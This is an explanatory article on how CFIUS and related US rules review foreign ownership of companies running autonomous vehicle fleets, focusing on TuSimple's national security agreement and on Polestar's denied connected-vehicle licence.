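# Foreign ownership review of companies that run AI-controlled vehicles, drones and infrastructure

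## How governments review foreign ownership, and why machine fleets are a hard case

In a foreign ownership review, a government examines a foreign purchase of a domestic company, or a foreign stake in one, and then allows it, attaches conditions or blocks it. In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) conducts these reviews. President Gerald Ford set up this interagency body, which the Treasury chairs, by executive order in 1975. Its early controversies concerned defense suppliers and seaports. More recently, CFIUS and other agencies have turned to companies whose software drives vehicles, flies drones or operates infrastructure. US officials put the self-driving truck company TuSimple under a security agreement, and they restricted Chinese and Russian technology in connected vehicles, which are road vehicles that exchange data with outside networks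 by radio. China limits the data that foreign carmakers may send home from Chinese roads.

### What an AI-controlled fleet is

An AI-controlled fleet is a group of machines that run the same software, report to one operator and act largely without a person at the controls. Robotaxis are the clearest example. Each car has cameras, other sensors and a cellular modem. Onboard software drives the car, while the operator's servers assign trips, collect recordings and let staff help cars that get stuck. The operator periodically updates the software on all the cars wirelessly, in what is called an over-the-air update.

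Tampering with a thousand ordinary trucks requires getting to each one, but anyone who holds a fleet operator's signing keys, the cryptographic secrets that mark an update as genuine, can tamper with the whole fleet by sending one file. The case for treating ownership as a security question is that whoever controls the company can, in principle, give orders to the employees who hold those keys.

Ownership is only a loose guide to who can access the software, though. A distant shareholder may have no practical way to get into it, while a supplier, a hacker or a disgruntled engineer may be able to without owning any shares.

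### From filing to decision

Most filings with CFIUS are voluntary. Companies file because a cleared deal gets a "safe harbor", which means the government cannot reopen it except in cases such as a material misstatement or a serious breach of the conditions. A deal that nobody filed stays open to review indefinitely, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026). Filing is compulsory for certain foreign investments in makers of sensitive technology, and for some deals in which an investor with substantial foreign-government backing takes a "substantial interest" in a sensitive US business. To meet that test, the investor's stake must carry at least 25 percent of the votes, under *§ 800.244 Substantial interest* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

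The parties can file either a declaration or a notice. A declaration is about five pages long, and CFIUS has 30 days to clear the deal, ask for a notice, start its own review or tell the parties that it cannot decide from the declaration alone. A notice is the full filing and, under the timetable in CFIUS's *Committee Composition*, opens a review of up to 45 days, during which the parties must normally answer questions within three business days. If concerns remain, an investigation of up to 45 more days follows, with one 15-day extension in extraordinary circumstances.

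During this period the committee may propose mitigation, meaning conditions that reduce the risk without blocking the deal. The companies usually accept them in a national security agreement, a binding contract with the government. If no conditions would be enough, or the companies refuse them, the parties can abandon the deal or CFIUS can send it to the President, who has 15 days to decide. Only the President can prohibit a transaction. To do so, he must find credible evidence that the foreign investor might take action that threatens national security, and must also find that other laws are inadequate to deal with the threat.

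The whole sequence officially takes 105 days, but parties who run out of time withdraw their notice and file it again, which restarts the clock. This happened with 51 of the 207 notices from 2025.

### Control, and stakes that fall short of it

Apart from some purchases of land, CFIUS can review only transactions in which a foreign person gains control of a US business, or a smaller stake that carries certain rights. It has no general power over foreign-made machines.

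The eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control* defines control as the power to "determine, direct, or decide important matters affecting an entity", whether or not the holder uses it. That power can come from a majority of the votes, board seats, a special share, a contract or an informal understanding among investors. Important matters include the budget, the dismissal of senior managers, the handling of proprietary information and the hiring of staff with access to sensitive technology. For a fleet operator, deciding the last two comes close to deciding who can access the machines.

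The regulation's worked examples show how little the percentage matters:

- A foreign fund with 7 percent of the votes controls the company if it can also terminate significant contracts.
- A foreign company with 9 percent controls it if it can veto the dismissal of senior executives.
- A foreign company with 13 percent and one of seven board seats does not, if it has only the standard protections for minority shareholders.
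- In a partnership where two partners hold 49 percent each and a third holds 2 percent, the third alone has control if it makes all the decisions.

The investor with 13 percent may still have to deal with CFIUS. Since February 2020 the committee has also had power over "covered investments", which FindLaw's *§ 31.800.211 Covered investment* reproduces from the regulations. These are non-controlling stakes in businesses that deal in critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. Any one of three rights is enough to bring such a stake in:

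- access to material technical information that is not public
- a seat or an observer's place on the board, or the right to nominate someone to it
- a say, beyond voting shares, in substantive decisions about the sensitive technology, infrastructure or data

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can review a foreign investor's purchase of 3 percent of a robotaxi company if the investor gets to read the company's unpublished driving code and the company counts as a sensitive business. Investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom can qualify for exemption. CFIUS generally cannot review an ordinary purchase contract under which a foreign supplier writes the same code without owning any of the company. It asks companies that file to mention any research on artificial intelligence or autonomous systems, even if it is a sideline, but it does not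 ask companies that aren't already before it.

### The risk test

When CFIUS has jurisdiction over a deal, it must base any condition or referral on an analysis of threat, vulnerability and consequence, supported by credible evidence. CFIUS defines *threat* as a function of the foreign person's intent and capability to impair national security. *Vulnerability* is the extent to which the nature of the US business exposes national security to impairment. *Consequence* is the effect on national security that could reasonably follow if the foreign person exploited the vulnerability.

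Suppose a foreign company offers to buy an operator of 2,000 robotaxis in one city. The threat depends on whether the buyer, or a government that can give it orders, has the intent and the ability to do harm. The vulnerability is that one update server reaches all 2,000 cars and that their cameras film the streets all day. The consequence might be 2,000 cars stopping in traffic during an evacuation. If the buyer is from a friendly country, the threat is lower, but the vulnerability and the consequence stay the same. Requiring two approved US engineers to sign off on every update lowers the vulnerability, whoever the buyer is.

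In this test, the threat always comes from a foreign person. CFIUS therefore has nothing to review when a careless domestic owner runs the same cars from the same server, even though a hacker could stop those cars too.

Timing also makes fleets hard to review, because CFIUS judges a deal at one moment and the operator may rewrite the software many times afterwards. The committee responds with mitigation terms that bind the company for years. Compliance must be verifiable, and the committee's sample measures include periodic source code reviews, limits on physical and remote access to systems, and outside audits. These measures suit a factory or a database fairly well, but when a fleet's software is updated often, periodic reviews cover only the versions that reviewers happen to examine.

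### The 2025 figures

CFIUS handled 347 filings in 2025, made up of 140 declarations and 207 notices, and investigated 114 of the notices. The total exceeds the number of deals because a notice that the parties withdraw and refile counts twice. Investors from China accounted for the most notices (33), but Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada lead when each deal is counted only once. At the end of the year, the committee was monitoring 234 mitigation agreements and conditions.

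Published accounts differ on how often CFIUS imposes conditions. The Congressional Research Service gives 25 notices, or 12 percent, while the law firm Covington gives about 8 percent and counts 15 new agreements. Both draw on the committee's annual report but include different measures. CFIUS cleared 15 of the 207 notices, or 7 percent, with mitigation agreements. It signed agreements on two more after the parties had abandoned their deals, to deal with leftover risks, which makes 17, or 8 percent. The total of 25 adds eight looser measures: conditions in letters that let five parties withdraw and abandon their deals, interim measures that CFIUS imposed in two cases while it was still deciding, and one set of interim measures that it negotiated. The annual report does not print this sum, but its items fit both percentages. The number of foreign buyers that went ahead under a lasting agreement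 is 15.

Monitoring agencies made 40 site visits in 2025 to check on those agreements, about one for every six agreements and conditions, down from 79 the year before. Covington thinks staff losses and competing duties explain the drop better than any loss of interest in compliance.

Most of the committee's penalties are also recent. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *CFIUS Enforcement* lists two civil penalties between 1975 and the end of 2022, and seven more for 2023 and 2024. The phone company T-Mobile received the largest, $60 million, for failing to prevent unauthorized access to sensitive data and failing to report some incidents promptly. Another company paid $8.5 million after its majority shareholders removed all the independent directors, which left the security director position required by its agreement vacant. An agreement that relies on particular people inside a company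 can fail if the owners remove them.

Outright prohibition is rare. Presidents have blocked 11 transactions to date, most of them in the past decade. Two of the orders never took effect: the 2020 order against ByteDance's purchase of Musical.ly, the app that became TikTok, and the 2025 order against Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel. More of the blocked transactions involved semiconductors than any other sector. None involved a vehicle, drone or robot fleet, so no presidential decision shows how the test applies to one.

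### What an owner may learn: the Ralls case

The public learns little about any of these cases. The law forbids CFIUS to disclose what companies file, and the committee will not confirm whether it is reviewing a deal. The owner has somewhat better rights to information as a result of a dispute over wind turbines.

In March 2012 Ralls Corporation, a company with ties to the Chinese machinery maker Sany, bought four wind farm companies in Oregon and began installing Chinese-made turbines. According to Akin Gump's *Court Orders CFIUS to Increase Transparency but Rejects Review of Presidential Determination* (2014), the US Navy had restricted airspace and bombing zones on or near each site. Ralls did not file with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) until June, after CFIUS warned that the Defense Department would otherwise start a case itself. In September President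 Barack Obama prohibited the purchase and ordered Ralls to sell.

Ralls sued, and in July 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the order had taken property without due process of law (Justia, *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments*, 2014). According to Squire Patton Boggs' *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the court required the government, at a minimum, to tell the owner what action it intends to take, give access to the unclassified evidence behind it, and allow a chance to rebut that evidence. Ralls had been free to present its own material to CFIUS, but the court held that this was not enough because the company could not answer concerns that nobody had explained to it.

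Under the ruling, the government may still withhold classified evidence, and the owner gains no right to challenge the President's final judgment, as JD Supra pointed out. Ralls had a property interest to protect because it had already bought the farms. Most buyers file before they close, so their claim to the same treatment is less certain.

A newer case suggests that courts are not extending the protection. In 2025 President Trump ordered the Chinese company Suirui to give up Jupiter Systems, a US maker of audiovisual equipment that it had bought in 2020. When Suirui did not comply, the Justice Department sued. The litigation continues, but according to Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50*, a federal district court has rejected due process challenges from Suirui's parent company and granted a preliminary injunction. The firm advises clients to assume that their practical remedy is to negotiate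 with the committee.

This probably means that a fleet owner will see only part of the government's case. The company already knows how its update server works, but the government's view of the investor's intentions is more likely to rest on intelligence, which it can withhold.

### Four tools

CFIUS is only one of the instruments that governments use on machine fleets. The others differ mainly in what sets them off.

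| Tool | What sets it off | US example | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership review | A foreign person buys into a US business | CFIUS | Machines that a foreign company builds abroad and exports |
| Product or supplier ban | A product, component or supplier has a forbidden foreign link | Commerce Department rule on connected vehicles | Often, machines already in use |
| Data rule | Certain data goes abroad or becomes accessible to certain foreigners | Justice Department's Data Security Program | Commands that travel the other way, into the machine |
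| Public list of named companies | An agency decides that a company meets a legal description | Defense Department's Section 1260H list of Chinese military companies | Companies not yet on the list |

Ownership review is more adaptable than bans, data rules or lists of named companies. Officials examine one deal at a time, in private, and can set terms that suit the company, but the process is slow and needs continued supervision. A ban costs less to run per company, because officials define a category once and need not show that any particular firm means harm, but it also shuts out harmless products in that category. Data rules apply whoever owns the company, so they can cover a domestic operator that stores its recordings with a foreign contractor. Listing a company does not in itself take its products off the market. It affects the company through the other consequences that Congress or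 agencies attach to the listing, and through customers who would rather not be seen buying from it. These tools can also overlap. The Federal Communications Commission's Covered List names companies and equipment, and new equipment on it cannot get the approval that radio devices need for sale in the United States.

New bans and data rules can also reduce CFIUS's role, since it may act only where other laws are inadequate. Covington reports that the Justice Department, which usually leads on deals involving a lot of personal data, sought mitigation in 14 percent of the cases it led in fiscal 2025, less than half its average rate over the previous five years. The firm attributes the drop to new priorities, more lenient treatment of investors without close ties to China and, perhaps, the Data Security Program taking effect.

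### Five feared harms

In a 2026 guide, CFIUS sorts the risks it finds most often into eight categories. One is physical closeness to a sensitive site, which was the problem with Ralls's wind farms. For a fleet of machines, the other seven amount to five harms.

*Data collection* means that the machines record information a foreign government could obtain. A robotaxi's cameras record faces, license plates and the gates of military bases, and its trip records can show where an official spends the night. This can happen while the machines are working normally, and the victims may never find out. The usual conditions restrict where the company stores data and who can open it.

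Someone who controls the machines could also stop them or put them to harmful use (*remote disabling or misuse*). The ability is easy to show, since any operator that can update or halt its vehicles remotely has it. Evidence that an owner intends to use it that way is much harder to find, and most disputes about foreign fleets involve this gap between ability and intent.

*Hidden flaws in software* are weaknesses that a developer plants, or finds and leaves unrepaired, so that somebody can exploit them later. An attacker who knows of one does not need the operator's keys, and the flaw can survive a change of owner. A planted flaw may look exactly like an honest mistake. Source code review helps with conventional programs but less with the parts of a driving system that engineers train on examples, because the behavior of those parts depends on millions of learned numbers that nobody can read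 line by line.

*Technology transfer* is the risk that designs, training data or engineers' know-how will leave the company. The obvious route is access to unpublished technical information, one of the three rights that make a small stake reviewable. Conditions have to be in place before the investor gains access, because no later agreement can make a rival forget what it has learned.

The last harm, *dependence on a supplier who can withdraw service*, does not require unauthorized access. A foreign company that provides updates, maps or spare parts can stop providing them, perhaps because its government tells it to, and the fleet gets steadily less safe or stops running. CFIUS addresses this with supply commitments, in which the company promises to continue service for a set period and to warn the government before changing it. These commitments bind only companies that have come before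 the committee, so a city that buys buses directly from a foreign manufacturer has only the protections in its purchase contract.

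## TuSimple, a self-driving truck company under a security agreement

Companies that sign a national security agreement with CFIUS seldom discuss it publicly. TuSimple, a San Diego developer of self-driving trucks, had to do so because it was listed on Nasdaq and some of its shareholders later sued. The public record therefore covers the agreement from the foreign investment that prompted it to the penalty that ended the dispute.

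The government's main worry was technology transfer. TuSimple's staff sent technical data to a state-owned truck maker in China during a six-month period before the restrictions took full effect. A few months later, the company's founders voted out the directors whose job was to enforce the restrictions.

### Chinese backing and a late review

Xiaodi Hou and Mo Chen founded TuSimple in 2015 to automate long-haul trucking. The company had engineers and raised money in both the United States and China. When it raised $55 million in November 2017, its backers already included the US chipmaker Nvidia and Sina, the company behind the Chinese social network Weibo (Korosec, 2017, *Chinese Startup TuSimple Just Raised $55 Million*). By March 2021, when it applied to list its shares, it had raised about $800 million and was losing $178 million a year (Caixin Global, 2021).

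Sina had invested through an affiliate, Sun Dream, which held 20 percent of TuSimple before the listing. Sina's chief executive, Charles Chao, and its chief financial officer, Bonnie Yi Zhang, both sat on TuSimple's board. CFIUS asked TuSimple to file a notice about Sun Dream's 2017 purchase only years after the deal closed, a risk investors run when neither party files. TuSimple listed in April 2021 with the inquiry still open and reached a valuation of $8.5 billion. According to Euronews (2022), TuSimple warned that the United States would order Sina to sell its stake if the company could not settle the government's concerns.

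The CFIUS inquiry was about Sun Dream, a large shareholder, but TuSimple's founders had more voting power. They held a special class of shares with ten votes each. The company's *Proxy Statement* (2022) lists 24 million of these and about 199 million ordinary shares, so the special class carried 240 million of 439 million votes, or 55 percent.

### What the agreement required

The agreement, dated February 18, 2022, ended the inquiry. Cheng Lu, then TuSimple's chief executive, called the outcome "a clean bill of health", although FreightWaves' *US takes limited oversight of TuSimple as foreign investment probe ends* listed several continuing duties under the agreement.

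Sun Dream, the investor, agreed that it would not add to its stake, that Chao and Zhang would leave the board when their terms ended in June, and that it would not nominate replacements. Officials could check all of this from share records and a list of directors.

The security agreement required TuSimple to keep certain data and technology from its Chinese subsidiary and other foreign businesses. The restricted material included source code and algorithms, according to Bloomberg News' *TuSimple Agrees to US Oversight, Concluding Probe*. Employees in the subsidiary and the rest of the company worked on similar products, so TuSimple had to divide its own engineering department.

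A technology control plan governed access to TuSimple's protected files. Such a plan is an internal rulebook that lists the files, where they are kept, who may open them, and how staff must record requests for access. It works best when the units it separates share little to begin with. TuSimple's *Form 10-K* for 2022 describes the US and Asian units as having separate engineering teams and code, so an auditor would mainly need to look for files that had moved from one unit to the other.

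TuSimple also had to appoint a security officer to run the plan within the company and a security director to sit on the board and chair a new government security committee made up of board members. Bottini & Bottini's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2024), filed for two shareholder plaintiffs, gives the fullest public description of the committee's powers. According to the motion, TuSimple could not release protected information without the committee's review and approval, and the company had to report regularly to federal agencies.

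If an engineer in Beijing requested the code that decides when a truck should change lanes, the storage system should block the request because the security plan marks that code as protected. If the engineer's manager insisted, the security officer would take the request to the committee, whose chair knows that the government is monitoring the company. If the committee approved the release, the monitoring agencies could later ask why. CFIUS cannot keep its own staff in every company's offices, so it relies on insiders who have a duty to enforce the agreement. The company pays for this arrangement, and it may be fined or have to accept an outside monitor if it breaks the terms.

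None of the published terms covers who could update or stop the trucks. In early 2022 TuSimple had about 75 self-driving trucks in the United States, most of which still carried a safety driver, so a hostile command could have reached only a small fleet. The terms suggest that the government worried more about losing the technology than about misuse of the trucks. Lu described the concern the same way when he compared the company's software to semiconductors, which countries also try to keep at home.

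### Transfers during the compliance period

In May 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that within about a week of signing the agreement, TuSimple was sending technical data to Foton, a truck manufacturer that belongs to the state-owned BAIC Group. According to Bellan (2025), who summarizes the Journal's findings in *TuSimple sent sensitive self-driving data to China*, the transfers continued until TuSimple's deadline for complying with the agreement, six months after it signed. The Journal based its report on hundreds of pages of correspondence. In a passage that OODA Loop reproduces from a February 2022 chat, a US-based employee wrote of Foton, "They want a lot of details."

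TuSimple's staff sent instructions covering server dimensions, brake designs, sensors, steering, power supply and chips. Foton also wanted data from test drives in Texas. Bellan calls the material "effectively the blueprint" of an American self-driving system. That may be a little strong, since most of these items are what a manufacturer would need to build a truck that can carry such a system, not the software that drives it. The Journal also found that employees routinely downloaded source code written by their American counterparts, but Bellan does not say how much of it, if any, reached Foton. Foton has an agreement with a Chinese military university to work on autonomous vehicles, so the transfers could have military uses.

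CFIUS investigated and, according to the Journal, found that the data sharing did not technically violate the agreement. The duties in a security agreement can take effect on different dates. A promise not to sell more shares to an investor can start at once, but other duties take time to carry out. TuSimple had six months, until about August 2022, to sort its files into protected and unprotected, change who could log in to which systems, and hire people for the new posts. Until then, it could send emails that would have breached the agreement after the deadline.

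The oversight posts were also empty at first. Reed Werner, a former Pentagon official who was to chair the committee, joined the board as security director only in April, about two months after the signing.

A grace period for building access controls is reasonable, but it need not cover new transfers. CFIUS could have required TuSimple to stop sending technical data to China on the day it signed the agreement and allowed six months for everything else. It could also have acted earlier, because it can impose interim orders while a case is open. The U.S. Treasury Department's enforcement page lists a $750,000 penalty from 2019 against a company that broke such an order by failing to restrict and monitor access to protected data. The TuSimple inquiry lasted roughly a year, and freezing transfers during that time would also have covered the weeks around the signing.

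Export controls, the rules that require a government licence to send certain technology abroad, still applied during the six months, because a compliance period in an agreement with CFIUS does not suspend them. The day after Bellan's article, Senator Josh Hawley asked the Justice Department to investigate TuSimple for possible violations of these rules. Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to AG Bondi on Export Violations*, also wrote that the company had shared its technology "in blatant disregard" of the agreement. That accusation goes further than the finding attributed to CFIUS, and ignoring obligations calls for a different remedy from using a gap in them.

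### Hydron

TuSimple had a second link to China through Mo Chen, one of its founders. In March 2021, while he was TuSimple's executive chairman, Chen started Hydron, which planned to build hydrogen-powered trucks that could run self-driving software. Hydron shared an office with TuSimple's China unit. The Journal's documents show that TuSimple negotiated a deal in 2021 for Hydron and Foton to develop autonomous trucks together.

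Bloomberg Law's *Saga of Chinese Trucking Firm Exposes US National Security Gaps* (2025) describes a dinner in San Diego in June 2022, the month Sina's Charles Chao left TuSimple's board. Chao showed TuSimple's chief executive a marketing video of a self-driving truck from Hydron, which Chao's company was backing. The security agreement had removed Chao from TuSimple's board, but it could not stop him from investing in Hydron, which was run by one of TuSimple's founders. It could only limit what TuSimple gave Hydron.

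In October 2022 TuSimple disclosed that its employees had spent paid hours in 2021 working for Hydron, time it valued at less than $300,000. It also disclosed that during 2022 it had shared confidential information with Hydron and Hydron's partners before the companies signed a non-disclosure agreement. Nobody had told the government security committee. TuSimple said it could not determine what the information was worth and did not know whether Hydron had passed it on.

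This sharing looks more like a breach than the Foton transfers do, because the agreement required the committee's approval. But TuSimple gave only the year it happened, and if that was before the August deadline, the same gap may have allowed it.

TuSimple has denied that the episode did serious damage, and its spokeswoman said the information would not let an outsider replicate its software (Air Freight News). In court, the company described Hydron as a possible truck supplier and denied that Hydron was a direct competitor. Young summarizes press reports that CFIUS had asked the Justice Department to investigate both founders and another executive for economic espionage. TuSimple responded that the anonymous claims did not match its own conversations with CFIUS (FreightWaves' *TuSimple denies report of push for espionage investigation*).

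### The founders remove the board

The independent directors acted on the Hydron matter. After the board's audit committee held an inquiry, the board fired Hou as chief executive on October 30, 2022. TuSimple contacted CFIUS about the matter. The company's shares fell 47 percent the day after the firing.

About ten days later, Hou and Chen combined their votes and removed all four independent directors, including Werner, the security director. Hou, the only director left, brought back Chen and Cheng Lu. FreightWaves' *Cheng Lu returns as CEO at TuSimple; independent directors dumped* puts the founders' class of shares at about 68 percent of the votes, while the suing shareholders put the founders' combined votes at 59 percent. The share counts in the proxy statement support the lower figure, but either was enough to remove the directors. TuSimple told investors that it had assigned nobody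 to the government security committee.

The company filled the vacancies within about two months. In December 2022 it named Michael Mosier, who had worked on national security at the Treasury and the Justice Department, as security director. On January 17, 2023, TuSimple (2023) announced that two more independent directors had joined the committee, after federal background checks and a statement from CFIUS that it had no objection.

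CFIUS therefore had a say in who joined the committee, but the founders could remove all its members in a single vote. An agreement can guard against this by forbidding the owners to remove a security director without the government's consent, or by putting the owners' votes into a voting trust, where independent trustees cast them. TuSimple's annual report mentions voting trusts among the conditions the government may place on investors. The published terms of TuSimple's own agreement restrict Sun Dream's role on the board but not the founders' voting majority.

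### The penalty

In May 2024 TuSimple settled with CFIUS without admitting fault. According to FreightWaves' *TuSimple plans to settle federal fraud lawsuit for $189M*, the settlement covered the 2022 vacancies in the security director's post and on the committee, as well as questions about whether the company had transferred intellectual property in violation of the agreement.

These facts closely match those of a company on the Treasury's list that paid $8.5 million in 2024 after its majority shareholders removed the independent directors. That settlement also closed an inquiry into transfers of intellectual property to third parties. The Treasury has not named the company, but it is very probably TuSimple.

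The Journal reported a different amount, writing that TuSimple paid $6 million. CFIUS may have waived part of the sum, as it offered to do in another case that year if the companies kept their promises, but nothing published about TuSimple confirms this.

Shareholders had sued TuSimple, accusing it of exaggerating the safety of its trucks and hiding the insiders' role in Hydron. In 2024 it agreed to settle the lawsuit for $189 million, more than 20 times the larger of the two figures for the CFIUS penalty. Insurers paid $15 million of the settlement, and all the defendants denied wrongdoing. The company itself had to pay the CFIUS penalty, so its outside shareholders bore part of the cost of a vote that the founders had won against the independent directors.

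The penalty came about 18 months after the vote that led to it. By then there was little left to protect in the United States. TuSimple had begun to wind down its US business in December 2023 and announced in January 2024 that it would leave the Nasdaq.

### The fight over the remaining money

TuSimple still had a lot of cash, and its shareholders feared that the cash and the technology would go to China. Two of them, Norman and Judith Wilhoite, asked a federal court to intervene on the company's behalf. On January 23, 2024, the judge barred TuSimple and the other defendants for 45 days from violating the security agreement with the government, giving trade secrets to Hydron or anyone abroad, or sending the proceeds of asset sales out of the country. CFIUS can seek an injunction itself, but in this case private investors obtained the order.

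The evidence behind the order was circumstantial. Hydron had declared its trucks "autonomous ready" 20 months after its founding, while TuSimple had spent more than seven years on its technology, and the judge accepted this as a sign that Hydron might have used TuSimple's secrets. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a truck designed to accept any company's driving software can be "ready" without containing any. TuSimple argued that nobody had shown that a theft had occurred, but at this stage the plaintiffs needed only to raise serious questions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2024). The parties later agreed to settle for $42.5 million and changes to the company's governance, according to BLB&G's *Wilhoite, et al. v. Hou, et al*, a page by one of the shareholders'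 law firms.

In 2024 some shareholders tried to stop TuSimple from moving about $450 million to its Chinese subsidiary, where it planned to make animation and other content with AI, including a film based on the science fiction series *The Three-Body Problem*. TuSimple renamed itself CreateAI in December 2024. Hou had handed his votes to Chen after the boardroom fight, and as of May 2025 he was in court trying to regain control of them so that he could push to liquidate the company.

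The company had first hoped to restart its self-driving business in China, but it told TechCrunch that the CFIUS agreement and the court orders made this next to impossible because they barred it from transferring assets there. This suggests that the agreement did constrain the company once its terms were fully in force.

### Whether such agreements can work

In his letter, Hawley asks the Justice Department whether national security agreements are adequate to control high-risk companies with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. The case gives critics several reasons for doubt. The company mostly polices itself, so the government depends on people it distrusts. The government may also learn of a problem late, and the public even later. The Foton transfers came to light three years after they began. Owners with a majority of the votes can also dismiss the people appointed under the agreement.

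Defenders of these agreements can argue that CFIUS imposed this one late and enforced it lightly. Sun Dream invested in 2017, but the restrictions did not take full effect until 2022, so American and Chinese engineers worked for the same company for five years with no such barrier between them. Enforcement was also at an early stage, as the Treasury issued its first guidelines on penalties in 2022, the year of the agreement. Christian Davis, a lawyer at Akin who represents companies before the committee, said in 2023 that the Treasury tends to work with accused companies on compliance, and that some people want more enforcement.

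The agencies sometimes send a letter recording the violation instead of imposing a fine. The Treasury says it generally reserves these letters for inadvertent first offenses that did no harm, but its examples include one sent to a company that failed to prevent unauthorized access to restricted intellectual property.

A 2024 case shows a stricter approach. The buyer of some of a US business's assets had agreed that the sensitive ones would go into a protected subsidiary when the deal closed, but they did not. CFIUS imposed an $18 million penalty, part of which it could waive, and the buyer agreed to sell its interest in the subsidiary. Because the duty applied from closing, the buyer could not gain access to the sensitive assets at any point after that without breaking the agreement.

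The defense has the better argument on the Foton transfers, since a freeze from the first day would have made them a breach. A freeze still might not have stopped them, because a fine of $6 million or $8.5 million is a modest deterrent for a company with hundreds of millions in cash, and a weaker one if it comes years later. Better terms could also have prevented the problem with the founders' vote. No wording could have undone the sharing that took place before 2022. Preventing that would have required CFIUS to review the investment when Sina made it.

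Since then US policy has moved toward the critics. President Trump's February 2025 memorandum, the America First Investment Policy, says that the government will stop using complex, open-ended mitigation agreements for investments from foreign adversary countries and will prefer specific actions that a company can complete by a set date. CFIUS cleared 15 deals with mitigation agreements in 2025, compared with 41 notices in 2022, or 23 percent of that year's distinct notices, according to Hogan Lovells.

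Parts of TuSimple's agreement would fit the new policy, such as the departure of Sun Dream's directors, which was a single step with a set date. Officials could also have required TuSimple to sell its China unit by a deadline. The company considered a sale in 2022 but dropped the idea in May 2023. A sale, however, would have given the buyer whatever technology the unit already held. The access limits, the committee and the regular reports have no natural end date, because engineers write new code every week and each version needs the same protection. If a government will not supervise a company indefinitely, it must either accept the risk that new code goes unprotected or block the investment.

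The policy on new agreements leaves existing ones in place. More than 200 agreements and conditions remained in force at the end of 2025, though site visits fell from 79 to 40 that year. Oversight of new truck developers with Chinese investors will depend largely on CFIUS, because the Commerce Department's connected-vehicle rule, which bans certain Chinese and Russian technology outright, does not cover heavy trucks.

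## Polestar, Ford and the dispute over what counts as Chinese control

The Commerce Department's connected-vehicle rule bans Chinese and Russian software in new cars from model year 2027 if it handles wireless communication or does the whole driving task, and will ban the two countries' communications hardware from model year 2030. It also bars carmakers under Chinese control from selling connected cars in the United States, even if all the software and hardware comes from elsewhere, unless Commerce grants a licence called a specific authorization.

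In 2026 Commerce granted a licence to Volvo Cars and refused one to Polestar. Both are Swedish brands, and the Chinese group Geely owns a majority of each.

### The control test

The rule covers any "person owned by, controlled by, or subject to the jurisdiction or direction of" China or Russia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025), the final text of the rule, defines such a person in four ways, and any one is enough:

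- someone who acts for a foreign adversary (in this rule, China or Russia), or at its order or request
- a citizen or resident of the adversary country who is not a US citizen or permanent resident
- an organization that has its headquarters, main place of business or legal registration there
- an organization anywhere in the world that the adversary owns or controls, including through people or companies in the first three groups

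Commerce defines control in nearly the same way as CFIUS. For CFIUS, control of a US business by any foreigner only opens a review. Commerce looks only for Chinese or Russian control, but it does so for companies in any country, and a finding of control triggers a ban.

The bureau, which is part of Commerce, illustrates the test with worked examples. They show how small a Chinese role can be.

| Situation | Result |
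|---|---|
| A Chinese state fund holds a 1 percent special share that lets it appoint a director and veto key decisions | China controls the company |
| A Chinese company holds a minority stake in a US business and can veto the dismissal of senior executives | China controls the business |
| Three of eight directors are Chinese citizens, and significant decisions need 75 percent of the board | China controls or directs the company |
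| One member of a committee that supervises management has Chinese government ties and used to be a director of a state-owned company | The company is subject to China's direction |
| A listed US company wholly owns a subsidiary in China | The subsidiary is subject to Chinese jurisdiction, but the parent is not |
| A US company pays a Chinese citizen in China to review its software, and may ignore the advice | The review alone does not make the software Chinese |

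Of the eight directors, the three Chinese citizens hold 37.5 percent of the votes. The other five hold 62.5 percent, short of the 75 percent needed for significant decisions, so they need the support of at least one of the three. The three cannot pass anything on their own, but the rule treats their power to block decisions as a power to decide.

That extends the test beyond the danger it addresses. Commerce fears that Beijing could take data from cars or manipulate them remotely. The power to block a merger does not by itself let directors order an engineer to open the update server. The department replies that Chinese law can compel companies, including their foreign subsidiaries, to help the security services. This argument is strong when a Chinese parent appoints the managers, but much weaker when a Chinese shareholder has only a veto.

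Commerce says that Chinese citizens who write code for a company outside China do not make its software Chinese, and neither do visa holders in the United States. But a director's citizenship can be decisive, as the board example shows.

Carmakers asked Commerce to define Chinese control by a fixed ownership percentage. Some commenters suggested the 50 percent threshold in the Justice Department's proposed data rule, and others the 25 percent threshold in the Energy Department's battery rules. Commerce rejected both because a company could restructure its shareholdings to fall below the threshold while its Chinese owner kept control. Another commenter wanted the test to depend on where engineers design the software, regardless of who owns the company. Commerce rejected that too, but said that the location of development, corporate structure and security practices would all weigh heavily in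 its licence decisions.

### Polestar's refusal

On June 25, 2026, Polestar announced that Commerce had denied it an authorization, so it must stop US sales starting with model year 2027. The control test was easy to apply because Geely, which is headquartered in China, holds a majority of Polestar.

Making cars in the United States did not exempt Polestar from the rule. The Polestar 3 is built at a Volvo plant in South Carolina, according to Popa (2026) in *Trump administration bars Polestar from selling new EVs in the US*. In one of the rule's examples, a Chinese company's subsidiary makes cars in the United States with software and modems from a supplier free of Chinese control, but still needs a licence to sell them. In a similar example, the bureau explains that such a company has privileged access to the car's systems before the sale. Polestar had warned as early as 2024 that the rule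 would "effectively prohibit" its US sales, including of cars made there, according to Mannes and Shepardson in *US cranks up pressure on China EVs with Polestar ban*.

Commerce therefore had discretion over whether Polestar could stay. The department made no immediate comment on the refusal, and two months later Polestar said it still did not know the reason. Carscoops' *Polestar Tells Dealers It Still Doesn't Know Why It Was Banned* (2026) summarizes a letter to dealers, obtained by the Wall Street Journal, in which Peter Wexler, Polestar's US head of product, gave the company's account. According to the letter, Polestar answered several rounds of questions in 2025, and officials then said they were preparing to approve it. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who oversees the bureau, reportedly told Polestar's leaders that they could reasonably expect a licence if Volvo got one.

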